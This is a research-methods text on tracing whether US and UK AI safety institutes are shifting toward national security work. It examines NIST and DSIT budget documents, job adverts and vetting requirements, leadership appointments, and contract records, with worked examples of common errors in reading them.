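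Treating the whole AI line as CAISI's budget would be a bigger error. About $46 million of it pays for NIST's other AI work, an amount that would stay the same in 2027. The entire increase above inflation would go to CAISI, whose share of the line would rise from about 20% to 37%.

General growth can't explain this, because AI is the only program for which NIST requested an increase. It proposed to cut quantum science by 32% from its base, biotechnology by 35%, fire and resilience research by 19%, and cybersecurity and privacy by 5%. The cybersecurity cut is much smaller than the others, but it fits better with the administration favoring AI than with it favoring security topics in general.

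All of this describes what the administration requested. By the middle of June 2026, House members had amended the proposal in markup, while the Senate was still working on its version. The House version gave NIST's laboratory programs $725.4 million, close to the $729.2 million requested. Gates and Szakal give no separate House figure for AI, and it can't be inferred from the laboratory total because members could have moved money between programs. The committee report that accompanies the bill may give one, since legislators often use these reports to tell an agency how much to spend on a particular task.

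The fiscal year began on October 1, 2026. When Congress has not passed appropriations by that date, it usually passes a temporary measure that keeps agencies' funding near the previous year's level and bars them from starting new activities. The $27 million is therefore best recorded as a request until there is an appropriation to compare it with.

### What the new money is for

NIST would spend $11 million of the increase for CAISI on rapid testing of American and foreign systems, to identify their "performance capabilities, vulnerabilities, and national security threats". The other $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations of the most capable models, to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

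The $11 million is hard to code by harm because it covers both performance and threats to national security. Under the codebook, ties go to the duty listed first, which here is performance, so the whole sum would go under standards and adoption. NIST's introduction to the same request instead begins with a general phrase about harnessing and securing commercial AI, then lists cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and Chinese models.

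I would code the $11 million both ways and report the range. Security topics make up 69% of the $16 million if all of the $11 million is for them, and 0% if the coder follows the rule strictly. This range is too wide to be useful, but a narrower one would be a guess, because NIST has put several tasks under one sum.

The $5 million also fits best under standards and adoption, because it pays for evaluations that don't focus on a single harm. The phrase "free speech" is better recorded in a note than coded under bias and other social harms, because NIST doesn't describe any damage to people here.

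The result is clearer for the second code, which covers how officials handle the work. The money would stay with a civilian agency, and NIST promises to use it to publish more test reports. The submission also breaks the increase down by type of purchase, with about $5.1 million for pay and benefits for 34 new posts and only $0.6 million for goods and services from other federal bodies. CAISI therefore could not be passing much of the increase to an intelligence agency through ordinary purchases. On this evidence, the request is partly about security topics, but officials were not proposing to handle them in the ways the plan lists as signs of securitization.

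Showing a change over time requires earlier documents, but the 2027 submission allows a small comparison between CAISI's existing funding and the requested increase. NIST describes the existing work as evaluating AI systems to promote American innovation, and mentions national security threats only when describing the increase. The work may be changing, or officials may have thought threats would be a better argument for new money.

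Comparing the 2025 submission, written by the Biden administration, with the 2026 submission, written by the Trump administration, would help distinguish these explanations. The coder should take the passage on AI from each, remove the dates and names, and apply the same rules to both. If national security threats appear only in requests for more money under both presidents, the wording is probably a way to win funding. If they also start to appear in descriptions of existing work, and obligations change to match, there is a better case that the center's work has changed.

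### The British case: finding UK AISI

A Main Estimate groups a department's spending under broad headings called subheads. DSIT (2026) places AI under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors" in the memorandum explaining its 2026-27 Estimate. The same subhead covers broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator.

Its capital budget rose from £238.3 million to £451.1 million in a year. Most of the increase funds computing power for AI research and Sovereign AI, a program that includes buying stakes in British start-ups. The memorandum names UK AISI only in a separate research and development (R&D) table, where its budget is £60 million, £9 million less than the year before. A researcher who used the subhead to measure AI risk work would therefore find a large increase in a year when DSIT planned to cut the main testing body's budget by 13%.

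DSIT added the R&D table because a parliamentary committee had asked for the information, and notes that the table isn't a firm spending commitment. Parliament votes on much larger totals, such as the department's whole capital budget of £15.2 billion, so the vote is poor evidence that members accepted any particular claim about AI and security.

Tracing UK AISI's funding over several years requires collecting figures from separate publications. In its R&D allocations of April 2025, DSIT (2025) gave the Institute £66 million for 2025-26. In plans published that October, DSIT (2025) allocated it £60 million for each of the next four years to maintain current operations. DSIT (2026) raised the 2025-26 figure to £69 million in its memorandum on the Supplementary Estimate. The annual report for 2025-26, by DSIT (2026), lists £240 million for the Institute, the total of the four £60 million allocations.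 In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury then promised an additional £120 million.

| Published | Period covered | UK AISI's budget | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2025-26 | £66m | first allocation |
| October 2025 | 2026-27 to 2029-30 | £60m a year | multi-year plan |
| February 2026 | 2025-26 | £69m | revised budget |
| May 2026 | 2026-27 | £60m | budget at start of year |
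| July 2026 | 2026-27 to 2029-30 | £240m in total | same plan, added up |
| October 2026 | single sum | £120m more | announcement |

The 13% cut comes from comparing the revised budget for one year with the first budget for the next. The first budgets for the two years were £66 million and £60 million, a fall of 9%. DSIT could still revise the £60 million figure, as it did the £66 million one.

None of these is an outturn. The first place to look for one is the notes to the annual accounts, under each of the Institute's names. Another is written answers to members of Parliament, who can ask for unpublished figures. Even a broad comparison of plan and outturn needs care. The accounts show £198 million of spending on digital, broadcasting and media in 2025-26, but list Ofcom and the data protection regulator separately, at £34 million and £11 million. The Estimate includes both in that subhead,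 so the researcher has to add £45 million to the outturn before comparing.

The Supplementary Estimate memorandum incorrectly states that UK AISI "was established at the start of 2025-26", and shows its R&D spending rising by £69 million, or "100%", from nothing in 2024-25. In a letter of February 24, 2025, Peter Kyle (2025), then science secretary, told a committee chair that he was renaming the existing AI Safety Institute, and DSIT's allocations that April describe the £66 million as continued investment. The spending most likely appears to start from nothing because the department began reporting the Institute separately in 2025-26. Read alone, the table would suggest that the government created a security institute within weeks of announcing the new name.

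The £120 million of October 2026 appears to reverse the earlier cut, but the amount it adds each year depends on the period it covers. Spread evenly over the three years from 2027-28, it would add £40 million a year and give the Institute £100 million a year, two-thirds more than planned. Over six years, it would add £20 million a year. The chapter on policy decisions in HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) is a good place to check, since Budget documents usually list each measure's cost by year.

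The Treasury's announcement lists the Institute under "AI Security", together with several other projects. *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK, counts more than £415 million for AI security, well over half of a package of over £700 million. The label covers both research on AI itself and the use of AI against other threats, so this share is weaker evidence that Britain is securitizing AI than it seems. The £120 million is for studying what AI systems can do and the risks they pose. Another £70 million is for a center that will use AI tools to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems, and £60 million is for cyber defenses that use AI. Of the £165 million for biosecurity, £100 million is for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats.

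In most of these projects, AI is the tool and the threat comes from hackers or germs. Of the four items that make up the £415 million, only the Institute's £120 million (29%) clearly pays for AI risk work as the codebook defines it. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, the Budget also provides £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The tally omits this item, but it belongs there because such incidents are a loss of control. The researcher should report the total with and without it.

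One sum, the £70 million for the center, does match the plan's first sign, because the center will be part of the National Cyber Security Centre, which belongs to the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. It counts only if a coder classes using AI to find software flaws as AI risk work. I would leave it out, because the flaws would need fixing even if no attacker used AI, but a reader could reasonably disagree.

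The table above will also need a new parent department. Computer Weekly reports that Andy Burnham's new government is disbanding DSIT and setting up a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. A member of the House of Lords asked for reassurance that UK AISI would keep its momentum. Future Estimates may well use different subheads, so the crosswalk should record the date the Institute's money moves, which could be later than the date its staff move.

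### When security budgets pay for civilian work

Security budgets fund part of TechFirst, a £187 million program that brings digital skills and AI lessons into classrooms and communities. In its Main Estimate memorandum, DSIT attributes a £22.7 million rise in day-to-day spending in one part of the department to extra money for cyber resilience and for the youth part of TechFirst, "funded from Integrated Security budgets".

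The phrase probably refers to the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for national security projects across several departments. It replaced the Conflict, Stability and Security Fund in 2024. Even for a project such as a coding class, a department that wants money from such a fund normally has to explain how the project would help national security.

A Paris School researcher could see this as a quiet form of securitization. Officials would have to present the lessons as a way to train future cyber defenders. They might then report to the fund on how many pupils went into security jobs, and choose schools or topics with that in mind. But the same entry could result from routine bargaining. If the education budget was tight and the security fund had money to spare, DSIT may have used the fund to pay for lessons it would have taught the same way anyway.

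The source of a school program's money doesn't show how much control the fund's managers have over the program. A researcher would also need the program's bid to the fund, the conditions attached to the money, and the lesson plans from before and after the funding. The managers have some control if they can veto content or receive data on pupils, but if they just receive a one-page report each year, the funding is mostly an accounting arrangement.

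The money here also moves in the opposite direction from the one in the plan, since a civilian department is spending from a security budget. Researchers should use separate columns for who provides the money and who spends it, or the two kinds of transfer will cancel out in the totals.

DSIT doesn't say how much of the £22.7 million went to TechFirst and how much to cyber resilience, and neither is clearly AI risk work. The memorandum also doesn't connect Integrated Security budgets to UK AISI. This entry is therefore not evidence that a security fund pays for AI testing.

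### Errors that create or hide a shift

The NIST and DSIT documents illustrate most of the common mistakes in reading budgets. In each row below, a researcher could copy every figure correctly and still get the wrong result.

| Error | Example | Misleading result | Better comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a request with money obligated or spent | NIST's AI line: 2027 request against 2025 obligations | up 91% | up 43%, against the 2025 appropriation |
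| Ignoring carry-over | NIST's AI line: obligations in 2025 and 2026 | up 83% | up 10%, using appropriations |
| Ignoring inflation | UK AISI: £60m a year from 2026-27 to 2029-30 | no change | down about 6%, if prices rise 2% a year |
| Including one-off money | NIST's whole budget: 2026 appropriation and 2027 request | down 54% | down 28%, without projects that members of Congress added |
| Missing a change in accounting rules | DSIT's day-to-day budget: 2025-26 and 2026-27 | down 22% | up 36% |
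| Counting an announcement twice | UK AISI: the Treasury's news story and the Budget four days later | £240m more | £120m more |

The accounting error is the easiest to make. In February 2026 DSIT reported a day-to-day budget of £1,177.5 million for 2025-26, and three months later it reported £917.8 million for 2026-27. Between the two reports, the Treasury moved depreciation, an allowance for the wear and aging of assets, into a different total. DSIT restated the 2025-26 budget as £675.5 million on the new basis, but a researcher who took each year's figure from that year's document would miss the correction.

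The subhead letters also changed. In the February memorandum, subhead C was part of Science and Research, and AI came under F. By May, AI was under C. A program that matched the two documents by letter would compare digital policy with most of the country's science budget. It is safer to match subheads by name and then check that their descriptions are the same.

Budget transfers between departments can look like new priorities. In June 2025 a team responsible for the government's cyber security moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, and its budget followed in the Supplementary Estimate. This raised DSIT's spending on cyber work, though total government spending on it may not have risen. Comparing the two departments' combined figures before and after the move avoids mistaking the transfer for an increase.

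Some transfers between departments are themselves evidence of securitization. During 2025-26 DSIT passed a net £65 million of capital budget to other departments. The memorandum identifies some of the recipients, such as the health department, but money could move from a civilian AI program to an intelligence agency in the same way. That transfer would appear in the Supplementary Estimate, if at all, and a researcher who read only the Main Estimate would miss it.

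Classified budgets are harder to correct for. Britain publishes a single total for its three main intelligence agencies, and the United States publishes little more than totals for its intelligence programs, so neither country's figures show what an agency spends on AI. Those agencies also do some of the same work as UK AISI and CAISI. The cost of the NSA's work on covered frontier models, for example, is unlikely to appear in NIST's tables. In Britain, GCHQ and the AI Safety Institute were partners in a Laboratory for AI Security Research. Sims reports in *Security Matters* magazine that the laboratory received an initial £8.22 million from central government. The partners may also have contributed staff and equipment from unpublished budgets.

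Suppose a civilian institute spends £60 million a year on testing AI, while an intelligence agency's secret spending on the same task rises from £20 million to £60 million. The intelligence agency's share of total spending doubles from 25% to 50%, but the published budgets show 0% in both years. Researchers should describe the share they calculate as a minimum, and shouldn't treat an unchanged share as evidence against securitization when an intelligence agency is known to do the same work.

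## Reading job adverts and staffing records

Job adverts add detail to the planned staff numbers in an office's budget. Each describes what the new employee will do, who may apply and which checks the successful applicant has to pass. Researchers need adverts mainly to measure the share of posts that require a security clearance, which is one of the plan's signs of securitization, but adverts often disappear within weeks.

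### Collecting adverts before they disappear

American federal agencies advertise most vacancies on USAJOBS, and British departments use Civil Service Jobs. USAJOBS lets researchers download details of past announcements, but the British site removes adverts after they close. *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's June 2026 advert for a new head, warns of this and suggests saving a copy. GOV.UK, the government's website, has a page for job adverts from the AI Safety Institute, but the page now only links to the Institute's own site. Part of the Institute's January 2024 job list survives because WiredGov, which republishes government announcements, copied it. Web archives can fill other gaps, though they may hold a list of vacancies without the linked adverts. The safest method is to visit each site every week and save every advert in full.

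Some recruitment happens outside the official job sites. In *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, Smith (2026) reports that CAISI used a Google form to invite experts to express interest in working with it as federal employees, guest researchers or nonprofit collaborators. The guest researcher and nonprofit roles would probably not appear on USAJOBS or among NIST's posts.

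| Field | What to record | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Title and team | both, as printed | treating a merged team as a new one |
| Duties | the full text | coding an introduction that many adverts share |
| Clearance | the level required, with any preference noted separately | counting a check that all staff undergo |
| Nationality rule | open to all, ordinary rule, or nationals only | treating US citizenship rules as a sign, though most federal jobs have them |
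| Pay | the total, including allowances | comparing base salaries |
| Dates | opening, closing and day saved | using the day a job board copied the advert |
| Origin | website and reference number | counting copies as separate jobs |

Someone who records only base salaries from job adverts can report a raise when total pay hasn't changed. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI* offered £85,000 to £95,000 at one level, of which £42,495 was base salary. By August, the base at that level had risen 11% to £47,355, according to the institute's *Expression of Interest*, but the total was the same.

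The allowance helps the Institute compete with AI companies. In 2024 the Institute asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, for a faster way to hire specialists, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Institute wanted to protect the public from the risks of advanced AI, so a Copenhagen School reader might see this as a request for special measures against a threat. But the Commission also describes the candidates as among the most heavily recruited people in their fields, which would be reason enough for a faster process.

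Copies of adverts inflate job counts. The AI Security Institute's *Privacy policy* says people can apply through Civil Service Jobs or Greenhouse, a commercial recruitment platform, so one post can appear on both. Other job boards then copy it. A program that removed only exact duplicates would count *Director AISI* twice, because a second board's copy is missing the pound signs and dashes. Reference numbers help, but they can be wrong. Two files attached to the director's advert have different numbers in their names, 363568 and 463568. It is safer to match the title, salary and closing date as well.

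Adverts that stay online for months can also distort counts. DSIT's *Senior Research Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* was still on a job board in June 2026, 16 months after the Institute changed its name. DSIT accepted applications for *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) from June 21 to December 15, so a researcher who counted open adverts on the first of each month would count it six times. Each advert should count once, under its opening date.

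### What NIST's 34 proposed posts are for

Budget documents sometimes list posts before anyone advertises them. In its 2027 submission, NIST gives titles for the 34 posts it wants to add to CAISI. These posts will exist only if Congress funds them.

| Title | Posts |
|---|---|
| AI Research Scientist | 5 |
| AI Evaluations Scientist | 5 |
| Research Engineer/Scientist | 4 |
| Computer Scientist | 3 |
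| IT Specialist | 3 |
| Administrative/technical support | 3 |
| Senior Cyber Offense Specialist | 2 |
| Member of Technical Staff | 2 |
| Physical Scientist | 2 |
| Data Scientist | 2 |
| AI Standards Architect | 1 |
| Program Manager | 1 |
| Management and Program Analyst | 1 |

Only the two Senior Cyber Offense Specialist posts, 6% of the total, have titles that are openly about security. The five AI Evaluations Scientists might test whether a model can write malware, or they might test how well it translates. Counting all five as security staff would raise the share to 21%.

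Coding by purpose gives a very different result. Security topics make up as much as 69% of the requested money, if all the rapid testing counts as security. If the posts were divided in the same proportion, about 23 would be for security. This is a rough estimate, because NIST doesn't assign posts to tasks.

The 6% measures how many people CAISI would hire specifically as security specialists. The 69% measures how much of the expansion NIST justified to Congress at least partly by citing security threats. A researcher can use either measure, but has to use the same one for every year. Coding an earlier year's posts by title and the 2027 posts by purpose could show a tenfold rise even if the mix of posts hadn't changed. The table doesn't list clearances, so neither figure shows how many of the 34 people would need one.

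Job titles probably understate the amount of security work. According to Smith, CAISI was looking for biosecurity experts and structural biologists as well as cyber experts, but none of the 34 titles mentions biology. Either none of the new posts is for these biology specialists, or NIST would hire them under a general title such as research scientist.

Job titles can stay the same while the work changes. *The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2020) analyzes newspaper job adverts from 1950 to 2000 and finds that much of the move away from routine tasks happened within occupations, which a study of titles alone would have missed. The adverts came from all kinds of employers, but looking beyond titles matters even more when an office calls most of its staff scientists or engineers.

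### UK AISI's adverts before and after the renaming

DSIT (2025) announced the Institute's new name on February 14, 2025. The surviving adverts from before and after that date are incomplete as a set, so they can show what kinds of jobs the Institute offered but not what share each kind made up.

Security topics appeared in the adverts from the start. The January 2024 list included team leads for cyber misuse, loss of control and model safeguards. That June, the AI Safety Institute (2024) advertised for researchers in five workstreams: chemical and biological misuse, cyber misuse, safeguards, autonomous systems and societal impacts. The societal impacts workstream covered trust in information, wellbeing and "unequal outcomes".

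Work on social harms continued after the renaming, but some of its topics changed. The Institute placed the Civil Service advert *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist* in the spring of 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*, advertised later that year, was for a role helping to prevent people from using AI to make child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images. The researcher would work with a child protection charity, the media regulator and the Home Office, which is responsible for policing. In May 2026 the Institute was hiring for a team that studies persuasion and people's relationships with chatbots.

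None of these adverts mentions unequal outcomes, and neither does the list of research areas on the AI Security Institute's *About* page. The page's omission is weak evidence that the work had stopped, because the page gives only examples. It also leaves out chemical and biological misuse, even though the Institute was hiring for its team on that subject in May 2026.

The AI Security Institute also merged two of its subjects. Cyber misuse and autonomous systems were separate workstreams in 2024, but by February 2026 the Institute was advertising for a single *Head of Cyber and Autonomous Systems*. Researchers coding the adverts now have to read the duties, because the team's name no longer separates cyber misuse from loss of control. The duties in *Cyber Security Researcher, AISI* are mostly building tests of models' hacking skills, even though the team's stated purpose includes reducing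 the risk of losing control of AI.

Much of the wording in the Institute's adverts changed less than its name. In 2024 the Institute introduced itself as advancing "AI safety for the public interest", and in April 2026 as advancing "AI security for the public interest". But the April advert for a research scientist still describes the job as research into AI safety. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer, AISI* and the cyber advert, on the same board that month, have the same introduction, so coding it in all three would triple the apparent use of "security". Two cyber adverts allow an even closer comparison. In January 2025 the Institute published *Research Engineer* (2025) for its cyber misuse team, and later, under its new name, it published *Cyber Security researcher*, whose opening text differs only in the name. Under the plan, a researcher would expect this pattern from relabeling.

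Employers also choose words to attract applicants. *More Than Public Service* (Linos, 2018) describes an experiment in which an American police force sent people different recruitment postcards. Messages about the challenge of the job or its career benefits tripled applications compared with the control group, while messages about public service had little effect. The study didn't measure change in the police force, but it suggests that the introduction to an advert is partly marketing. Duties and entry requirements are better evidence, because the employer has to apply them.

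### Which posts require a clearance

British civil servants undergo a baseline check of their identity, right to work and criminal record. National security vetting has three main levels above this baseline. A Counter Terrorism Check (CTC) is for posts close to likely terrorist targets, Security Check clearance (SC) is for regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting (DV) is for frequent access to top secret material. Under the plan's rule, only vetting beyond the baseline counts.

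| Post | Date of advert or copy | Vetting | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior software engineer | June 2024 | baseline | ordinary rule, with secondment possible for others |
| Societal resilience scientist | April 2025 | baseline, CTC eligibility preferred | possibly any |
| Research scientist | April 2026 | baseline | ordinary rule |
| Cyber security researcher | April 2026 | baseline | ordinary rule |
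| Two engineers, chemical and biological team | May 2026 | SC, possibly DV | British only |
| Director | June 2026 | SC | ordinary rule |

Under the ordinary rule, British and Irish nationals and many Commonwealth and European citizens are eligible. The cyber researcher's job is openly about hacking but needs only the baseline check. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist* advert, online in October 2025, is for a team that tracks where AI is heading and briefs senior officials. The person hired might study the labor market, yet the post requires SC and a willingness to undergo DV, which the title doesn't suggest. This may be because the research scientist needs to read intelligence reports, while the cyber researcher mostly builds test environments.

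In June 2026, The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised for a cyber specialist eligible for Developed Vetting (DV), a stricter requirement than UK AISI set for its own cyber researcher. The need for access may also explain this requirement.

The two posts restricted to British nationals are the table's best sign of security handling, but they don't show a change. Showing one would require a 2024 advert for the same team, including its vetting terms. Such an advert may have existed, because the Institute's general advert that June told applicants with a particular interest to check whether the relevant team was also advertising separately. If the earlier post was already limited to British nationals, the renaming didn't introduce the restriction.

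The preference for CTC eligibility that appears in the table after the Institute's renaming more likely reflects which website carried the adverts than a change in vetting. The software engineer, research scientist and cyber adverts use the civil service's standard security wording, which mentions only the baseline. On its own job board, the Institute adds a "strong preference" for people eligible for a CTC, even in its July 2026 call for cyber staff, *Expression of Interest*. A researcher who compared 2024 adverts from one site with 2026 adverts from the other would conclude that vetting had become stricter, when it might not have.

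The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page in November 2026. Other staff must meet the ordinary nationality rule. The New York Times reported that an American leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards, in an article The Indian Express republished as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

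Coders should also note when an employer asks for security experience, and whether it is a requirement or something weaker. In early 2026, DSIT listed a national security background as one of several suitable backgrounds in *Strategy Lead, AI Security Institute*, and as desirable but not essential in *Transformative AI Engagement Officer*. A research advert from the AI Security Institute that February instead described the national security community as a source of expertise for the team's risk models.

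### What a leader's career can show

Leaders' careers are another possible sign of securitization, because people often bring contacts and habits from earlier jobs. UK AISI's founding director was a generalist civil servant whose official biography, *Ollie Ilott*, lists work in the prime minister's private office, on Brexit and on the COVID response. Adam Beaumont took over as interim director in autumn 2025. He had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, and his biography, *Adam Beaumont*, also mentions crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents.

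Journalists quickly drew conclusions from the appointment of a former GCHQ official as interim director of the UK AI Security Institute. In *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Transformer wrote that the appointment seemed to cement the Institute's focus on national security and would probably strengthen its ties to intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, called it a step toward security and defense and away from safety.

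Hersey's conclusion goes too far, because an appointment can't show that work on safety shrank or that the new director caused any change that followed. Ministers may have wanted closer ties with GCHQ, but they may also have wanted someone in government who already managed AI researchers. Beaumont's post was also temporary. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (August 2026) reported that he was going back to GCHQ and that Henry de Zoete would be director.

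De Zoete still held the post at the end of November 2026, according to his GOV.UK biography, *Henry De Zoete*. He advised the prime minister on AI in 2023 and 2024, when he led the Institute's creation, and had earlier co-founded a company that switched households to cheaper energy deals. Anyone who treats Beaumont's arrival as proof of a move toward security would also have to treat de Zoete's, less than a year later, as proof of a move away from it.

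The duties of the job are more informative than either career. The Institute's June 2026 advert lists policy, national security, operations and relations with the national security community as the director's responsibilities. A chief research officer of equal rank leads on science. The post therefore includes security work, even though the current director's career was in politics and business. An advert for the founding director's post would show whether the security work is new.

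Coding the whole leadership on fixed dates is better than following one person. A June 2026 copy of the *About* page names five leaders: Beaumont, two people who had worked at OpenAI, an Oxford academic and a technology investor. Only Beaumont came from an intelligence agency, so replacing Beaumont with de Zoete reduces that share from one in five to zero. In such a small group, a single departure can determine the result. CAISI also changed directors in 2026, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) describes its acting director that summer as a former dean of engineering.

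### Adverts, posts, FTEs and people

Staffing figures can count four things. An advert shows that an organization intends to hire. An authorized post, which American budgets call a position, is permission to employ someone. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one year of full-time paid work, so two people who each work half-time for a year make one FTE. People in post are those employed on a given day.

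| NIST's AI line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 81 | 93 | 127 |
| FTEs | 67 | 82 | 111 |

NIST had 81 AI positions in 2025 but used only 67 FTEs, mainly because positions can stand empty for part of a year. It also expects recruitment for CAISI's 34 new positions to take time, so it assumes that a quarter of their working time will be lost in the first year, which leaves 25 FTEs. NIST's 2027 request for 127 positions would be an increase of 57% over 2025 in positions, or 66% in FTEs. Both figures cover all of NIST's AI work, not just CAISI. Comparing the 67 FTEs of 2025 with the 127 positions requested for 2027 would wrongly give growth of 90%.

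A researcher who tracks only staff can also miss cuts to a program's budget. NIST's proposed 32% cut to quantum science, for example, would keep all 130 positions and 121 FTEs and take the money from contracts, grants and equipment.

British figures for people in post need the same care. In May 2026 the New York Times put UK AISI's staff at roughly 100, and a month later the Institute gave the number as about 200 in its advert for a director. The staff is unlikely to have doubled in a month. DSIT reports more than 100 technical staff, so the newspaper's figure probably leaves out people in policy and operations.

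Job adverts are the least reliable guide to the Institute's size. Its general advert of June 2024 could fill jobs in any of the five workstreams, and its 2026 calls for expressions of interest might not fill any jobs. In November 2026 the Institute stated on its careers page that it had no open technical roles, but the page also listed an opening for a workplace technology engineer. A lack of vacancies could mean that the Institute had stopped growing, or that it had just filled its posts.

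## Searching contract databases

Staff figures leave out the work that an office buys from others. A testing body can pay companies, charities and universities to write its tests or recruit its volunteers, and most purchases above a modest size leave a public notice. The notice lists the supplier and the price, and often briefly explains why the buyer wanted the work. Notices can be hard to find because their titles may not describe the work. For example, UK AISI signed a £5 million contract in 2025 for help in recruiting people for its studies, and the notice was titled "5000000".

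### What a contract record holds

| Field | What it holds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | the office that signs the contract | one purchasing team may sign for several departments |
| Funding agency | the body whose money pays, a separate field in US records | easy to confuse with the buyer |
| Supplier | the organization that signs | others may do the work |
| Product code | a standard category of goods or services | it gives the kind of service, such as research, but not the harm |
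| Description | the buyer's own words | it may be one line, or text copied from an older notice |
| Ceiling | the most the buyer may spend under the contract | the buyer often spends far less |
| Obligation | what a US agency has legally committed so far | it can start low and grow |
| Modifications | later changes to the value, dates or work | an older copy may stay online unchanged |
| Competition | the legal route and the number of bids | the route can suggest a direct award when many firms bid |

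The funding agency matters most for detecting the plan's first sign, money moving to security bodies, because an intelligence agency could pay for AI tests that a civilian agency buys. Product codes matter least. UK AISI used the same code, "research services", for a contract on cyberattacks and one on AI's effects on ordinary people. Product codes can narrow a search, but they can't replace the codebook.

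### Where to look

USAspending, the US Treasury's site, is the place to trace federal spending. Researchers can filter by agency, supplier, product code, date and words in the description, then download the results with each contract modification in its own row. The Pentagon's contract data appear there about 90 days late.

SAM.gov has the notices that agencies post before and after a purchase. In a sources-sought notice, an agency asks who could do the work. In a solicitation it asks for bids, and in an award notice it names the winner. These notices usually explain the purpose of the purchase in more detail than USAspending's short descriptions. NIST's award notices become inactive 15 days after the award, so the search has to include inactive notices.

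Britain publishes contract notices on Contracts Finder, which covers small and large contracts, and Find a Tender, which mainly covers large ones. The Procurement Act 2023 took effect on February 24, 2025, and since then departments have posted new purchases on Find a Tender. Orders under older arrangements still follow the old rules and can appear on either site. The new rules began ten days after the government renamed UK AISI, so a change in the number or form of its notices that spring may result from the new rules rather than the renaming.

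Neither British site reliably shows what a department eventually paid, but departments publish monthly lists of payments above £25,000, which a researcher can search by supplier.

### A search procedure

The search should start with known buyers, under every name in the crosswalk. For UK AISI, these include "DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial", a purchasing team shared by the science department (DSIT) and the energy department (DESNZ). The commercial site Stotles therefore lists *AISI ChemBio*, a chemistry benchmark for language models, under DESNZ. The parent department, DSIT, also needs its own search because it may buy AI testing elsewhere. For example, its *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) concerns a new center for AI testing tools.

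Researchers can next search for known suppliers. For example, the think tank RAND works on AI risk, and a search for its European branch shows that DSIT (2026) paid it £348,959 to develop ways of monitoring risks from AI in critical national infrastructure. Supplier searches also return irrelevant work, such as an order from NIST (2024) for cybersecurity analysis and email support from Analygence, a company that also writes cyber tests for NIST.

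Keyword searches come last and should cover descriptions as well as titles, because some titles don't describe the contract. Besides "5000000", the Institute's examples include "235084", for a biology contract, and DSIT's *Justification* (2025), for a review of the Institute's risk assessment methods by the French group SaferAI. Useful terms include "frontier model", "evals", "uplift" and "safeguards". Broad terms return ordinary technology purchases, such as the one in Govly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Processing Support Delivery Order to Prometheus Computing*. A search for "AISI" also returns a record of £150,000 that DSIT allotted to security tests of the Institute's own applications, which the codebook excludes.

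The researcher then has to remove duplicates. Award numbers are the best guide, and on Find a Tender a procurement identifier links all the notices about one purchase. DSIT (2026), for example, published three notices in three weeks about one contract with Avella Security. But the same contract can have different numbers on different databases. DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024), on Find a Tender, is a £195,434 award to the AI security company Pattern Labs. On Contracts Finder, where this contract has a different number, DSIT (2024) later raised the value to £293,151 but left the old sum in the award section. Adding the two figures would overstate the contract's value by two-thirds.

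It is sometimes unclear whether two notices describe the same contract. Two DSIT notices dated November 13, 2024, both titled *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner*, have the same supplier, dates and award of about £298,000, but one has an upper value of £600,000 and the other £900,000. They look like one contract, so it is safest to count it once, note the doubt and ask the department.

### Measuring how well the search worked

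Precision and recall measure the quality of a search. Precision is the share of hits that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant contracts that the search found.

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{relevant hits}}{\text{all hits}}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{\text{relevant contracts found}}{\text{all relevant contracts}}$$

Suppose a search returns 620 notices, and 500 contracts remain after the researcher removes duplicates. She reads a random sample of 100 and finds that 60 are about AI risk work. Estimated precision is 60%, so about 300 of the 500 contracts are probably relevant. With a sample of this size, true precision could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

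Recall is harder to measure, because nobody has a list of every relevant contract. She can build a test list from other sources, such as suppliers' announcements and answers to members of Parliament. If the list has 50 relevant contracts and her search found 40 of them, recall is 80%. Dividing the 300 relevant contracts she found by 0.8 suggests a total of about 375, so the search missed around 75. The real total is probably higher, since contracts that suppliers announce are likely to have clearer descriptions than the rest.

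Recall by number can also be high when a search misses much of the spending. If the 40 contracts she found are worth £8 million and the ten she missed are worth £7 million, including one worth £5 million, recall is 80% by number but only 53% by value.

She should calculate both figures separately for the periods before and after the suspected shift. Suppose an office signs 20 security contracts every year but describes them more clearly after it gets a new name. If recall rises from 50% to 80%, the search finds 10 contracts the year before the name change and 16 the year after, so the office seems to have increased its security purchases by 60%.

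### A purchase by UK AISI

DSIT (2025) published a notice titled "5000000" on September 18, 2025, four weeks after signing the contract. The supplier is Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research. "AISI" appears only in the description, and the Institute's full name is further down, beside the contract number.

The contract covers about 20 "human uplift" studies and 20 to 40 "human impacts" studies. Uplift studies usually test whether people with access to an AI system do better at a task, often a dangerous one, than people without it. The notice doesn't define impact studies, but the name suggests they examine effects on the people who use AI. In the codebook, uplift studies would usually go in one of the misuse rows and impact studies under social harms.

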